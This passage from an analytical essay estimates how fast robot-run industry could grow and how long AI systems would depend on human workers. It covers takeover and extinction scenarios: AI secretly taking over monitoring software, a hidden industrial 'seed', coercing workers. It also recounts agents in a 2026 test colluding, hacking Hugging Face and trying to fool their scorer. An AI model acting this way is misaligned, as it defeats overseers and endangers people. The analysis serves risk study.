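In the second phase, robots and other machines gradually replace the human workers, as in stages 4 and 5. No single robot needs to be able to build another, as long as the whole network of mines, factories and power plants can make all of its own parts and machines, including the robots that run it. Many of the first robots might be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later factories would not need to leave room for people.

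Davidson and Hadshar tried to estimate how quickly such a network could double with today's physical technology, if AI systems could control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Their first method divides the value of the equipment and buildings in a factory by the value the factory adds each year. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, it could in principle pay for a copy of itself in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought used

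$$T \approx \frac{\text{capital}}{\text{value added per year}} = \frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}.$$

The note gives both amounts in billions of dollars, but they should be in trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) puts manufacturing value added at $2.668 trillion for 2022, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the bureau's capital estimates, puts capital at $5.464 trillion. The mistake does not affect the ratio of capital to value added, which is about two years.

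The choice of capital measure affects the result much more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* (2026) puts the property, plant and equipment of manufacturing corporations at $2.372 trillion at the end of 2025. Dividing this by the $2.896 trillion of value that manufacturing added that year gives only ten months. Company accounts generally record a machine's original cost minus depreciation, whereas the $5.464 trillion figure reflects current prices. Current prices are better for this purpose because a growing robot industry would have to build its factories new.

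The simple ratio also leaves out compounding and wear. If new factories started producing immediately, capital would grow by $2.668/5.464$, or about 49% a year, and would double in $\ln 2/0.49 \approx 1.4$ years. If, for illustration, a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.8 years. A more serious omission is that manufacturing does not include mines or power plants, which a self-copying network would also have to build.

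Davidson and Hadshar adjust the two-year doubling time for several factors. Two of them lengthen it: large factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores human labour, which is roughly half the cost of producing capital. But automated factories could run all night, which would shorten it. Davidson and Hadshar also assume that very capable AI managers would cut the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, which brings their estimate to about a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from this assumption about managers, for which there is little direct evidence.

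Their second method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much, and expert AI control might double that again, so it would earn about $240,000. At a cost of $100,000 per robot,

$$T \approx \frac{100{,}000}{40{,}000 \times 3 \times 2} \approx 0.42 \text{ years, or 5 months}.$$

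This estimate leaves out most of the cost of new factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner can spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, the owner would have to recover the whole cost in that year, so each robot's share would be ten times as high. Building factories in weeks instead of the current one to two years would also be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then cut it to about a year or less because AI would replace the human engineers and managers whose pay is included in the robot's price.

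They rightly put less weight on this method. Robots could earn a human wage only while they were scarce. With a hundred million of them in use, each would earn much less, although it could still do as much physical work. The result also depends heavily on the price of a robot. Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, did almost the same calculation and found that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

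The note's main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but its appendix concludes that it is "a few years". The longer estimate seems safer for the first factories. Davidson and Hadshar point out that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high. But each was a single product that could draw on a much larger human economy for materials, machines and workers.

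### Learning curves and very small machines

Doubling times might shorten, because goods usually get cheaper to make as industries produce more of them. If robots and factories cost half as much to build, the same machines could build twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are 1 to 10 for chemicals, 2 to 10 for energy, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips needed only 0.2 doublings, but their history is unusual.

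If costs halve after every $n$ doublings of the robot population, and the first doubling takes $T_0$, the doubling that follows $k$ earlier ones takes

$$T_k = T_0 \times 2^{-k/n}.$$

If the first doubling took one year and $n = 3$, the next three would take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. Ten doublings would take 4.4 years, compared with ten years if each doubling took a year. Davidson and Hadshar think $n$ is probably between 1 and 5, so ten doublings would take between 2 and 5.8 years.

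No trustworthy data was found for robots themselves. The slowest part of the system could also hold back the rest, so cheap robots would not help much if transformers or chip-making machines remained expensive. Lower costs do not necessarily mean faster construction either, since a cheaper factory may still have to wait for its foundations to set. The formula clearly fails at some point, because with $n = 3$ it would allow an unlimited number of doublings in less than five years.

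The third phase in the Forethought note is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things from the bottom up. Small organisms tend to reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks under good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest doubling time that technology might eventually reach.

They also checked whether the Earth would run out of room for robots before growth became this fast. If each robot used 100 watts, like a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about $10^{14}$ of them, a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. With $n = 3$, a billionfold increase would shorten the doubling time about a thousandfold, from a year to a few hours. But no one has seen a learning curve for robots continue through anything like a billionfold increase. Living things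 are also an imperfect comparison, since a fruit fly finds its food ready-made, while a self-copying factory has to refine its own metals.

In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill kept the same three phases and discussed the case for weekly doublings. Weekly doublings could matter if superhuman AI found a way to skip the robot phase, and Cotra also gives that possibility some weight. The estimates for robots and factories are much better supported, because those machines already exist.

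### Growth in a fully automated economy

A dollar of manufacturing capital might buy a robot arm, a warehouse or a vat for making cheese, and only some of these help to build more factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) addresses this problem with input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from all the others. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points.

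Binder asked how fast this economy could grow if machines did all the work and it used its output to build more of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to find the maximum growth rate. The idea is easiest to see with only one industry. Let $a$ be the fraction of each unit of output that the industry uses up in production, including wear on its machines. Let $k$ be the capital it needs for each unit of yearly output, and $s$ the share of the remaining output that it reinvests. Then the growth rate and doubling time are

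$$g = \frac{s(1-a)}{k}, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{g}.$$

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that $a = 0.4$, $k = 0.9$ and the industry reinvests everything, so $s = 1$. It then grows at about 67% a year and doubles in just over a year. With 402 industries, the calculation has to find the mix that grows fastest while each industry still gets enough inputs from the others. That mix would contain many more machine tools and power plants than today's economy, and far fewer restaurants.

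Binder found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Reinvesting only half the output lengthened the doubling time to 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories is also of little use without more workers to run them, but this limit would disappear if machines could do the work.

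The model assumes no new science, no superhuman AI and no improvement on 2017 production methods, which makes its estimates conservative. However, it leaves out the rising cost of extracting raw materials. Binder argues that rising extraction costs would not matter much, because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil would run short after the economy had grown several times over, and switching from fossil fuels to solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at current costs.

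Binder's result agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two are not entirely independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for helping to suggest the comparison between capital and value added. Both calculations use recent American production data and assume that machines can do every job. The calculations give good reason to think that self-copying industry could grow very fast, but they provide no evidence about when machines will be able to run it.

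The one-year figure also applies only near the end of the transition, when automation is complete or nearly complete. For the earlier stages, Binder used a simpler model with 71 sectors that starts from today's economy, as though human-level AI had just arrived. In this model, there are few robots at first and not enough machine tools to make them. Investors compete for machinery and construction workers, physical goods become more expensive, and more people may go to work in factories. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, but overall output takes several years to double.

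This slower build-out matters more for loss of control than the later yearly doublings, because in those first years AI systems could do nearly all intellectual work while people still did much of the construction, maintenance and mining.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Binder's assumption that machines can do every job is the easiest part of his model to doubt. He replies that a few exceptions would not prevent rapid growth, because people could move from the automated jobs to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

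The arithmetic is correct under the right conditions. Suppose people do all the work now, and each unit of output later needs only a fraction $f$ of the human labour it needs today. With the same number of workers, output can reach

$$Y_{\max} = \frac{Y_0}{f}.$$

For $f = 0.05$ this is 20 times today's output $Y_0$, or about 4.3 doublings. If machines could do 99% of the work, people could support a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings. By then AI systems might well have learned to automate the rest.

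But this only works if the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. Suppose the last 5% consisted of repairing chip-making machines, and only the current technicians knew how. Production could not grow without more technicians, however many drivers were out of work. Work at a remote mine would limit production in the same way if few people were willing to move there. AI direction would help with training, perhaps a lot, so large growth is still plausible. But a 20-fold increase is the upper limit in this argument, and some industries would stop growing before they reached it.

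Fast growth in stage 4 would also not show that AI systems could do without people. An economy could grow 20-fold and still fall short of adequacy if it needed people for the essential tasks that remained.

### Lee's reasons to expect slower progress

Timothy B. Lee doubts that working robots will arrive soon or spread quickly once they do. His median estimate for the arrival of self-sufficient AI is fifty years away, compared with about ten years for Cotra. He gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving. Lee and Cotra disagree more about when rapid factory growth could begin than about how fast it would be.

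Lee's best evidence comes from robots he has reported on. About six years before the conversation, he saw Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University. They were simple boxes on wheels that carried lunches at four miles an hour, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back. Driverless cars also took longer than expected. Ten years ago Waymo's software could handle about 99% of situations, but nobody could predict how long the remaining improvements would take. The cars work now, but Waymo still needs years to expand its fleet and get regulatory approval.

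Lee expects humanoid robots to be harder still. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is difficult for current robots. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week would also be nearly useless in a factory. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots.

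Cotra replied that thousands of humanoids already existed and that their main weakness was probably their AI rather than their bodies. If so, better AI could suddenly make many existing robots useful. Binder takes a similar view, noting that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. People with simple hook prostheses also farm and weld, so imperfect hands may be good enough for much industrial work. Lee partly agrees, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned other machines around them, for example with bigger knobs.

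Repairs are a stronger objection. Suppose a robot population would double every year if no robots wore out, a continuous growth rate of 0.69 a year. If the average robot lasts two years, losses reduce the net rate to 0.19, and doubling takes about 3.6 years. If the average robot lasts less than about 17 months, the population shrinks. However, robots would be only a small part of an automated economy, and in Binder's model even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips had little effect on growth. Robots that lasted six months instead of five years might therefore be tolerable, but robots that broke every week would not.

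Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, practical knowledge that workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on this knowledge because automating chip production would be so profitable. She also expects future systems to learn new tasks by reading, experimenting and correcting their mistakes. The profit argument is a good one for chip factories, where demand already exceeds supply. For the thousands of less profitable suppliers further up the chain, she relies on general-purpose robots being able to learn whatever is needed, which is much less certain.

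The delivery robots and driverless cars are useful warnings, but human engineers developed both. Human-level AI could do much of that engineering faster, though road tests and regulatory approval would still take time. Lee's history is therefore better evidence about the years before human-level AI than about the years after. If human-level AI arrives late, his longer forecasts become more plausible, even if Binder is right about factory growth.

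Cotra and Lee agreed on much of the evidence that could change their minds. Cotra wants a graph of progress in robotic hands and a measure of how much of each step in AI production is already automated. Lee would watch the number, cost and durability of humanoids, and said that a rapid rise in their number, even if they weren't very good, would suggest he was wrong. The almost fourfold increase in early 2026 is some evidence against his view. It would be much stronger evidence if most of the robots were doing factory work, or if anyone had shown that they lasted for years without expensive repairs.

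### From 20,000 robots to 100 million

A simple example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose there are 20,000 capable robots, roughly the number of humanoids that manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026, and an automated economy needs 100 million. The population must grow 5,000-fold, which takes

$$\log_2 5{,}000 \approx 12.3 \text{ doublings}.$$

If robots can only come from factories that other robots have built, the wait depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

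| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Forethought's robot earnings, before factory costs | About 5 years |
| 1 year | Forethought's adjusted estimate; Binder's automated economy | About 12 years |
| 2 years | Forethought's manufacturing capital, before adjustments | About 25 years |
| 6 years | Latest doubling of the world's robots | About 74 years |
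| 1 year at first, then falling | Learning curve with costs halving every 3 doublings | About 4.5 years |

In practice, people would convert existing factories rather than wait for 20,000 robots to build a whole industry from scratch. Humanoid robots contain metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors, much like cars, and carmakers already produce roughly 90 million vehicles a year. If carmakers converted half of this capacity within a year and made one robot in place of each car, they would produce 45 million robots a year and reach a total of 100 million a little over three years after starting the conversion.

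The conversion could easily take longer. Carmakers do not make robotic hands, and their suppliers would need new equipment to make precise joints and touch sensors. People would also have to give up half of the world's new cars, and they would do that only if the robots were already very useful. But a humanoid needs far less material than a car, so a converted factory might make several robots for each car it used to produce. A few years is a reasonable estimate if the design works and companies or governments prioritize the conversion. That also fits Binder's build-out, in which robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years.

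Without a crash programme, reaching 100 million robots through the current growth in sales would take longer. If shipments reached half a million in 2030, as Smart Analytics Global expects, and then doubled every year, the total number built would pass 100 million in about 2037. That is close to Cotra's ten-year horizon, but shipments would have to keep doubling for seven years after 2030, and the 2030 forecast may itself be too optimistic. The total also includes robots that have worn out.

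A rapid build-out of robots would start in factories staffed by people, who would convert the production lines, make many of the parts and repair the first robots. Better software would not let AI systems skip this step, so for the first few years they would depend on the people whose work the robots would soon take over.

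## How long AI systems would still need human workers

If AI systems need people to run power plants and make chips, those people could soon bring the systems to a stop by refusing to work. That power might not prevent an AI takeover, because rulers have always depended on other people's labour, and many have still held power for a long time. How much protection it gives depends on how many workers the AI systems need, how hard it would be to replace them, and what the systems are trying to do.

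### What keeps a data centre running

A model can be stored on a hard disk for years without maintenance, but it can act only while it is running, and running a large model takes a lot of hardware. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman discussed a future model that takes up 80 terabytes. Just holding it in memory would take a thousand chips with 80 gigabytes each. Smaller versions could run on fewer chips, with some loss of ability. The chips would still need power, cooling and repairs, and people now do nearly all of that physical work.

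| What a data centre needs | Who does the physical work | How long it might last without them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Plant crews, fuel suppliers, line workers | Hours to months on most grids |
| Cooling | Technicians who service pumps, fans and chillers | Until an essential part fails |
| Servers and cables | Technicians who replace broken parts | Gradual losses over months and years |
| New chips | Chip factory staff and equipment makers | Existing processors last about 5 to 7 years |
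| Raw materials | Miners, refiners, drivers | Until stocks run out |

The chip lifetime comes from *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. The other entries are rough judgements, since no one has tested how long a national grid would run unattended.

Electricity would probably fail first. Supply has to match demand from second to second, which AI systems could manage from a computer, but they could not deliver coal or clear a fallen tree from a power line. A hydroelectric dam or a nuclear reactor might run for weeks or months if nothing triggered its safety systems. Solar panels can last 25 to 30 years with little attention, although their electronics wear out sooner and a data centre would need batteries at night. An AI population would therefore be more likely to outlast its human workers with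 its own power supply than on the public grid.

Chips would give it more time. Suppose a running chip is equally likely to fail at any age and lasts $L = 6$ years on average. Without replacements, the fraction still working after $t$ years is

$$e^{-t/L}.$$

If chips failed at a constant rate and lasted six years on average, 37% would still work after six years, 19% after ten and 4% after twenty. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million AI workers on OpenAI's 2025 hardware, about 250,000 would be left after twenty years. If most chips instead wore out at nearly the same age, almost all of the workers would be gone after seven years. But AI systems could make the chips last longer by running them cooler and keeping most of them switched off as spares. A lack of new chips would stop an AI population from growing and might eventually end it, but a broken cooling pump could shut down a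 data centre on the first day.

### How many people an AI population needs

In her debate with Lee, Cotra proposed measuring this dependence directly by mapping the whole chain of AI production, counting the people, machines and power plants needed to sustain an AI population of millions, and tracking how the number of people changes over time. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. Lee had suggested a similar number for a society at stage 3, in which AI directs human manual workers.

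Neither number comes from a count, and it isn't obvious whom to include. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said it was very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A technician in a chip factory needs food, roads and a doctor. Counting everyone who supports the technicians could make the total several times larger.

Even so, tens of millions of people is a small part of humanity. Forty million would be about 0.5% of a world population of 8 billion. A misaligned system that understood its needs would have a reason to keep those people alive, along with whoever fed and looked after them, but it would not have the same reason to spare everyone else.

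According to Cotra and Lee's discussion, the threat depends heavily on whether AI needs a million human workers, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. A system that needs 20 million workers also needs a functioning society around them, but it might find 500 in a single town. Cotra worries that once thousands or hundreds are enough, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep an AI population going.

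Cotra's ten-year forecast for self-sufficiency implies a rapid fall in this number. Going from 20 million people to 1,000 takes about 14 halvings, so over ten years the number would have to halve roughly every eight months. Self-sufficiency would require it to reach zero. A yearly count would show whether the number was falling at close to this rate, although the last few thousand jobs could be much harder to automate than the first few million.

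Lee expects that AI systems would need far more human workers than the thousands Cotra suggests, though he does not know whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace cables, crawl under buildings to connect them, cut timber and work in mines. Even if robots left only a little of this work to people, it would be spread around the world, and a worker in Taiwan couldn't help at a mine in Chile.

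His argument depends more on the number of places than on the amount of work. One way to write this is

$$H = F + hN,$$

where $H$ is the number of people needed, $N$ is the number of AI workers, and $h$ is the human labour that each AI worker adds. $F$ is the number of people needed to keep every essential site open, however little it produces. Better robots would reduce $h$, and a smaller AI population would reduce $N$, but neither would necessarily reduce $F$.

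Suppose, for illustration, that the chain has 10,000 essential sites and each needs one person present at all times. A week has 168 hours, so staffing each site with people who work 40-hour weeks takes 4.2 people. The whole chain would need 42,000 people even if robots did everything else, which is far more than a thousand but far fewer than tens of millions.

AI systems could get by with fewer human workers if they cared more about surviving than about producing as much as possible. They could store several years' supply of a mineral and let the mine close, or send one crew from site to site. Lee's argument is therefore weaker for a small AI population that only has to survive the next ten years than for one that wants to keep growing and needs the whole world economy.

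The number of workers is also a poor measure of how replaceable they are. As long as much of the chip industry's knowledge is unwritten, AI systems need its current engineers, and a few thousand of them could cause enormous trouble by refusing to work. If an AI system could talk any able-bodied person through the same work, it might need just as many people, but none of them would have much bargaining power. Cotra also raised this question. A useful count would include how long it takes to replace each group of workers.

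### What harm, takeover and extinction require

An AI system can do serious harm while depending on people for everything. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran in data centres that people built and maintained, and that dependence didn't stop them. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compared AI systems without bodies to a huge group of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thought it would be reasonable to worry about both.

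The comparison leaves out the AI systems' dependence on Earth. Unlike people on another planet, AI systems in our data centres would lose their electricity if our power stations failed. A misaligned system therefore has a reason to avoid some kinds of damage, if it cares about surviving and understands what it needs to survive.

An AI's need for human workers might not protect people if the system isn't capable enough to understand that need. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody had told to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of a villain without thinking through the consequences, and gains control of a large share of the world's computing, communications and power. Later it needs maintenance and tries to phone the right people, but nobody is there to answer,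 and the AI doesn't survive either.

Takeover is more demanding, because AI systems would have to keep enough people working after taking power. People might keep working without approving of the new rulers, because they were deceived, paid or threatened, or because they saw no better option.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on dangers to humanity, gives a historical example in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands then surrendered. The figure excludes soldiers killed in the preceding days of fighting. Germany also had a large army in the country, which AI systems in stages 1 to 3 would not have unless people fought for them. Still, the example shows that a conqueror can gain control of a workforce without killing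 most of it.

People might also keep working because they did not know anything was wrong. In Shulman's main scenario, AI systems secretly take over the software that people use to monitor and train them. Companies receive good reports and keep building data centres, robots and factories. Their employees could still cut the power but would see no reason to.

Shulman said AI systems' servers would stay vulnerable to physical destruction until the systems either had infrastructure that could survive without people or controlled human society. Because control of society would be enough, a takeover would not have to wait for full automation. But an AI government that openly relied on millions of unwilling workers would be fragile, because those workers could sabotage its cables, pumps and fuel supply. Dependence on human workers is probably a bigger obstacle to holding power openly than to gaining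 it in secret.

Extinction requires much more. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, examined with two colleagues how AI could kill every human. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he wrote that an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that created the threat, get people to help it while hiding its actions for long enough to succeed, and keep operating without human support.

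The last requirement is that the AI keep running long enough to kill everybody, which would usually apply even if it did not value its own survival. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Isolated communities would try to stay isolated, so the AI would have to find them after the society that ran its data centres had collapsed.

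Self-sufficiency may be a firm requirement for causing human extinction only if the AI's goals include its own survival. In one RAND scenario, an AI arranges the production of very powerful greenhouse gases. Vermeer's team concluded that a few hundred megatons of these gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. Some of them stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so their effect would continue even if the AI stopped working. The scenario is difficult because people would have to produce an enormous amount without anyone noticing or intervening.

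The Existential Risk Observatory also objects to judging the danger by whether AI could kill everyone directly. It argues that once people have lost control, an AI could cause extinction by any method and over any period. The AI could first order people to build the robots that would replace them, in which case its need for human labour would delay extinction without giving anyone a way to prevent it.

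### Whether an AI could kill everyone and survive

The AI Impacts essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, who compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. The essay points out that this would be a defeat for people but not necessarily a victory for the AI. If it happened in a society like today's, nobody would be left to run the grid or make replacement chips. Each step in chip production depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, whose engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience, so killing them would probably doom the AI.

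AI Impacts argues that even if a very intelligent system worked out how to do all these jobs itself, it could not be sure of its ability without practice. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but most people have such hands and can't make a chip. A system that killed everyone before testing its skills would be risking its whole future on them.

An AI could first practise doing without human workers, but the essay argues that people would be much more likely to notice it running its own chip factory or power grid than lying about its aims. Planned Obsolescence similarly suggests that a near-term system attempting a takeover would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this.

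This works better for the early stages than for the later ones. A secret chip factory would look very suspicious in 2026. In stage 4, companies would be using AI systems to run chip factories, and a misaligned system could learn everything it needed by doing its job well. AI Impacts warns that asking an AI to prove it can reproduce itself is obviously dangerous, but ordinary commercial automation could provide much the same proof without anyone asking.

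The essay also considers an AI that enslaves or persuades the necessary experts until it has learned their skills. It says this would be hard because the experts are numerous and live in many countries with different politics. That is a good objection in stages 1 and 2, but it gets weaker as the AI needs fewer people and as AI systems learn to guide unskilled workers through skilled jobs.

Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that the usual reason to expect an AI to seize power is that it has long-term goals, and it would need to survive to pursue them. Without such goals, it would have less reason to kill everyone. AI Impacts acknowledges that this does not cover every case, since some people kill others and then themselves.

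Readers on LessWrong disputed the scenario more than the logic. One argued that an AI able to kill everybody at once would be capable enough to secure its independence first, and would be unlikely to make such an obvious mistake. Another expected a power-seeking AI to keep some people working, possibly for several generations, because it could then become independent in the least time and with the fewest resources. That reader also thought the AI might find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or already have enough automated industry to spend years learning the rest.

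In these replies, critics largely concede that killing everyone too early would be a mistake for the AI, but argue that a capable system would avoid it. The AI Impacts argument is therefore some reason to think sudden extinction is less likely in the early stages, but almost no reason to think takeover is.

An AI that acted too early might still survive by using the millions of chips, cars and solar panels that people left behind. Suppose it had 1,000 capable robots and needed a million to restart chip production. That would take about ten doublings, or ten years if the number doubled every year and twenty if it doubled every two years. At the failure rate used above, 19% of the running chips would still work after ten years and 4% after twenty, and the AI could also use spares.

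The AI's survival would be less certain than it sounds, because the doubling times come from estimates for a working industrial economy. A thousand robots searching through empty factories would multiply far more slowly, and one accident could destroy many of them. Waiting until robots were common would be much less risky for the AI, unless it thought people were about to discover or replace it.

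### Shulman's industrial seed

Shulman described how an AI might reduce its dependence on human workers without controlling the world's supply chains. It would build a compact set of equipment, or "seed", at a remote site. The equipment would make tools, those tools would make better tools, and eventually the site could rebuild a whole industrial economy. He compared the seed's compactness to that of digital storage, which can hold an enormous library in very little space. The seed might resemble a much more advanced 3D printer that could make many different things, though less efficiently than today's specialised factories.

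The seed would not have to be efficient. It would only have to produce parts faster than they wore out. If it produces a fraction $p$ of its own equipment each year and loses a fraction $d$, then

$$M(t) = M_0 e^{(p-d)t},$$

where $M_0$ is the amount of equipment at the start. With made-up values of $p = 0.3$ and $d = 0.1$, the seed would double about every 3.5 years and grow a thousandfold in 35 years. If $p$ were below $d$, it would shrink. The formula also assumes that the seed can make every part it needs. A site that made all its own motors and steel but no chips would eventually stop, however fast the rest of it grew.

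A working seed would make threats against AI systems less effective. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side fearing its own destruction. Shulman thought a misaligned AI might not mind losing most of its copies, because training and ordinary use constantly create and delete copies, and goals that survive this process may not involve keeping any particular copy alive. If a few copies and a seed survived, the AI could start a war that destroyed nearly everything else, and then rebuild from the seed.

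He conceded that such a seed would have to be very large unless AI systems first developed more advanced technology. A very large site would be hard to hide and would probably take a lot of human labour to build. A compact seed would be more dangerous, but nobody has shown how to make one, and chip production is about the hardest industry to fit into a remote building.

One reason to take the idea seriously is that a single cell contains the machinery to copy itself. Shulman mentioned engineered organisms that could do physical work or computation and would multiply quickly without mines or chip factories. He preferred to discuss scenarios with less new technology, since there was more doubt about whether such organisms would work. If superhuman AI invented such technology and skipped the robot stage, which Cotra also considers possible, counting robots would give no warning.

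### What dependence rules out at each stage

The table assumes that the AI understands what it needs and wants to survive, and that it has no industrial seed.

| Stage | Does dependence rule out serious harm? | Takeover? | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People lead and AI assists | No | No, but tens of millions must keep working | Yes |
| 2. AI does most AI research | No | No, but people must still run physical industry | Yes |
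| 3. AI directs human manual workers | No | No, and workers are easier to replace | Yes |
| 4. Robots do most physical work | No | No, and a few thousand people might be enough | Yes, while any of them are essential |
| 5. AI is self-sufficient | No | No | No |

In stage 1, AI systems that took power would also need people to improve them, so researchers could halt progress by refusing to cooperate. Researchers would lose most of that leverage in stage 2, while technicians and power workers would keep theirs. Stage 3 could weaken the technicians' position even before robots replace any of them, because their knowledge would no longer be scarce.

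Stage 4 is the hardest to judge because the remaining people might be essential or might only make production cheaper, and possibly neither they nor the AI systems would know which. An AI that wrongly believed it could manage without people might kill everyone and then slowly break down. A "yes" in the last column does not rule out deaths short of extinction. If an AI population needed 100,000 people, and perhaps a million more to support them, more than 99.9% of humanity could die and it would still have its workers.

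An AI population that had just become self-sufficient, at stage 5, could survive without people but might grow much faster with their help. It would therefore have some practical reason to keep human workers until production reached supremacy, the last of Cotra's thresholds.

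## What harm misaligned systems could do without robots of their own

Until machines can do physical work without people, misaligned AI systems would have to act through computers and human helpers. Shulman told Patel he expects they would start with methods that require a lot of knowledge and very little equipment. An AI population might have millions of expert workers but own no vehicles or machinery, so it would need ways to turn expertise into money, labour and protection.

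His examples were breaking into computer systems, stealing money, hiring people, threatening governments with biological weapons, and making deals with countries that have fallen behind in AI. He thought AI systems would combine these methods. Some are already within reach, while others would need much more capable AI.

### Breaking into computer systems

Hacking takes a network connection, skill and computing time, and AI agents can have all of these in stage 1, when people still lead AI research. Shulman urged particular attention to hacking, partly because the tools for monitoring AI are also software. Intruders can copy private data, steal money, interrupt services and sometimes damage equipment that has online controls. But they may lose their access once the owners notice, change the passwords and rebuild the servers.

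The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this skill with a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In 2026 AI completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in a later test. The improvement could be luck, because with so few runs, two equally good models would differ by at least this much 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

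If the improvement is real, it may not have required a big change in ability. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that the model completes each one with probability $p$. Then

$$p^{32} = 0.3 \text{ gives } p \approx 0.963, \qquad p^{32} = 0.6 \text{ gives } p \approx 0.984.$$

The chance of failing at any one step would have fallen only from 3.7% to 1.6%. An attacker who can retry also doesn't need to be very reliable. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. In a real company, however, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff, and a simulation is a poor guide to how a model would cope with people trying to remove it.

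### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and tells it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated system without open internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Many agents also had enough computing time to work for days, so they kept looking for other ways to pass.

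Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents all installed software from the same internal store, and on July 8 one of them used the name of a folder there to ask for help with an impossible task. Other agents found the message and replied in the same way. Within a few hours, more than 50 were posting. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

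The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments and told other agents to recruit helpers. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with much more time. The group also wasted a lot of effort on duplicate work and bad theories.

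Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they wanted to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), reported instead that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test.

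An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records from private datasets, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Many agents were in more than one group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI was not checking how agents got their flags, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

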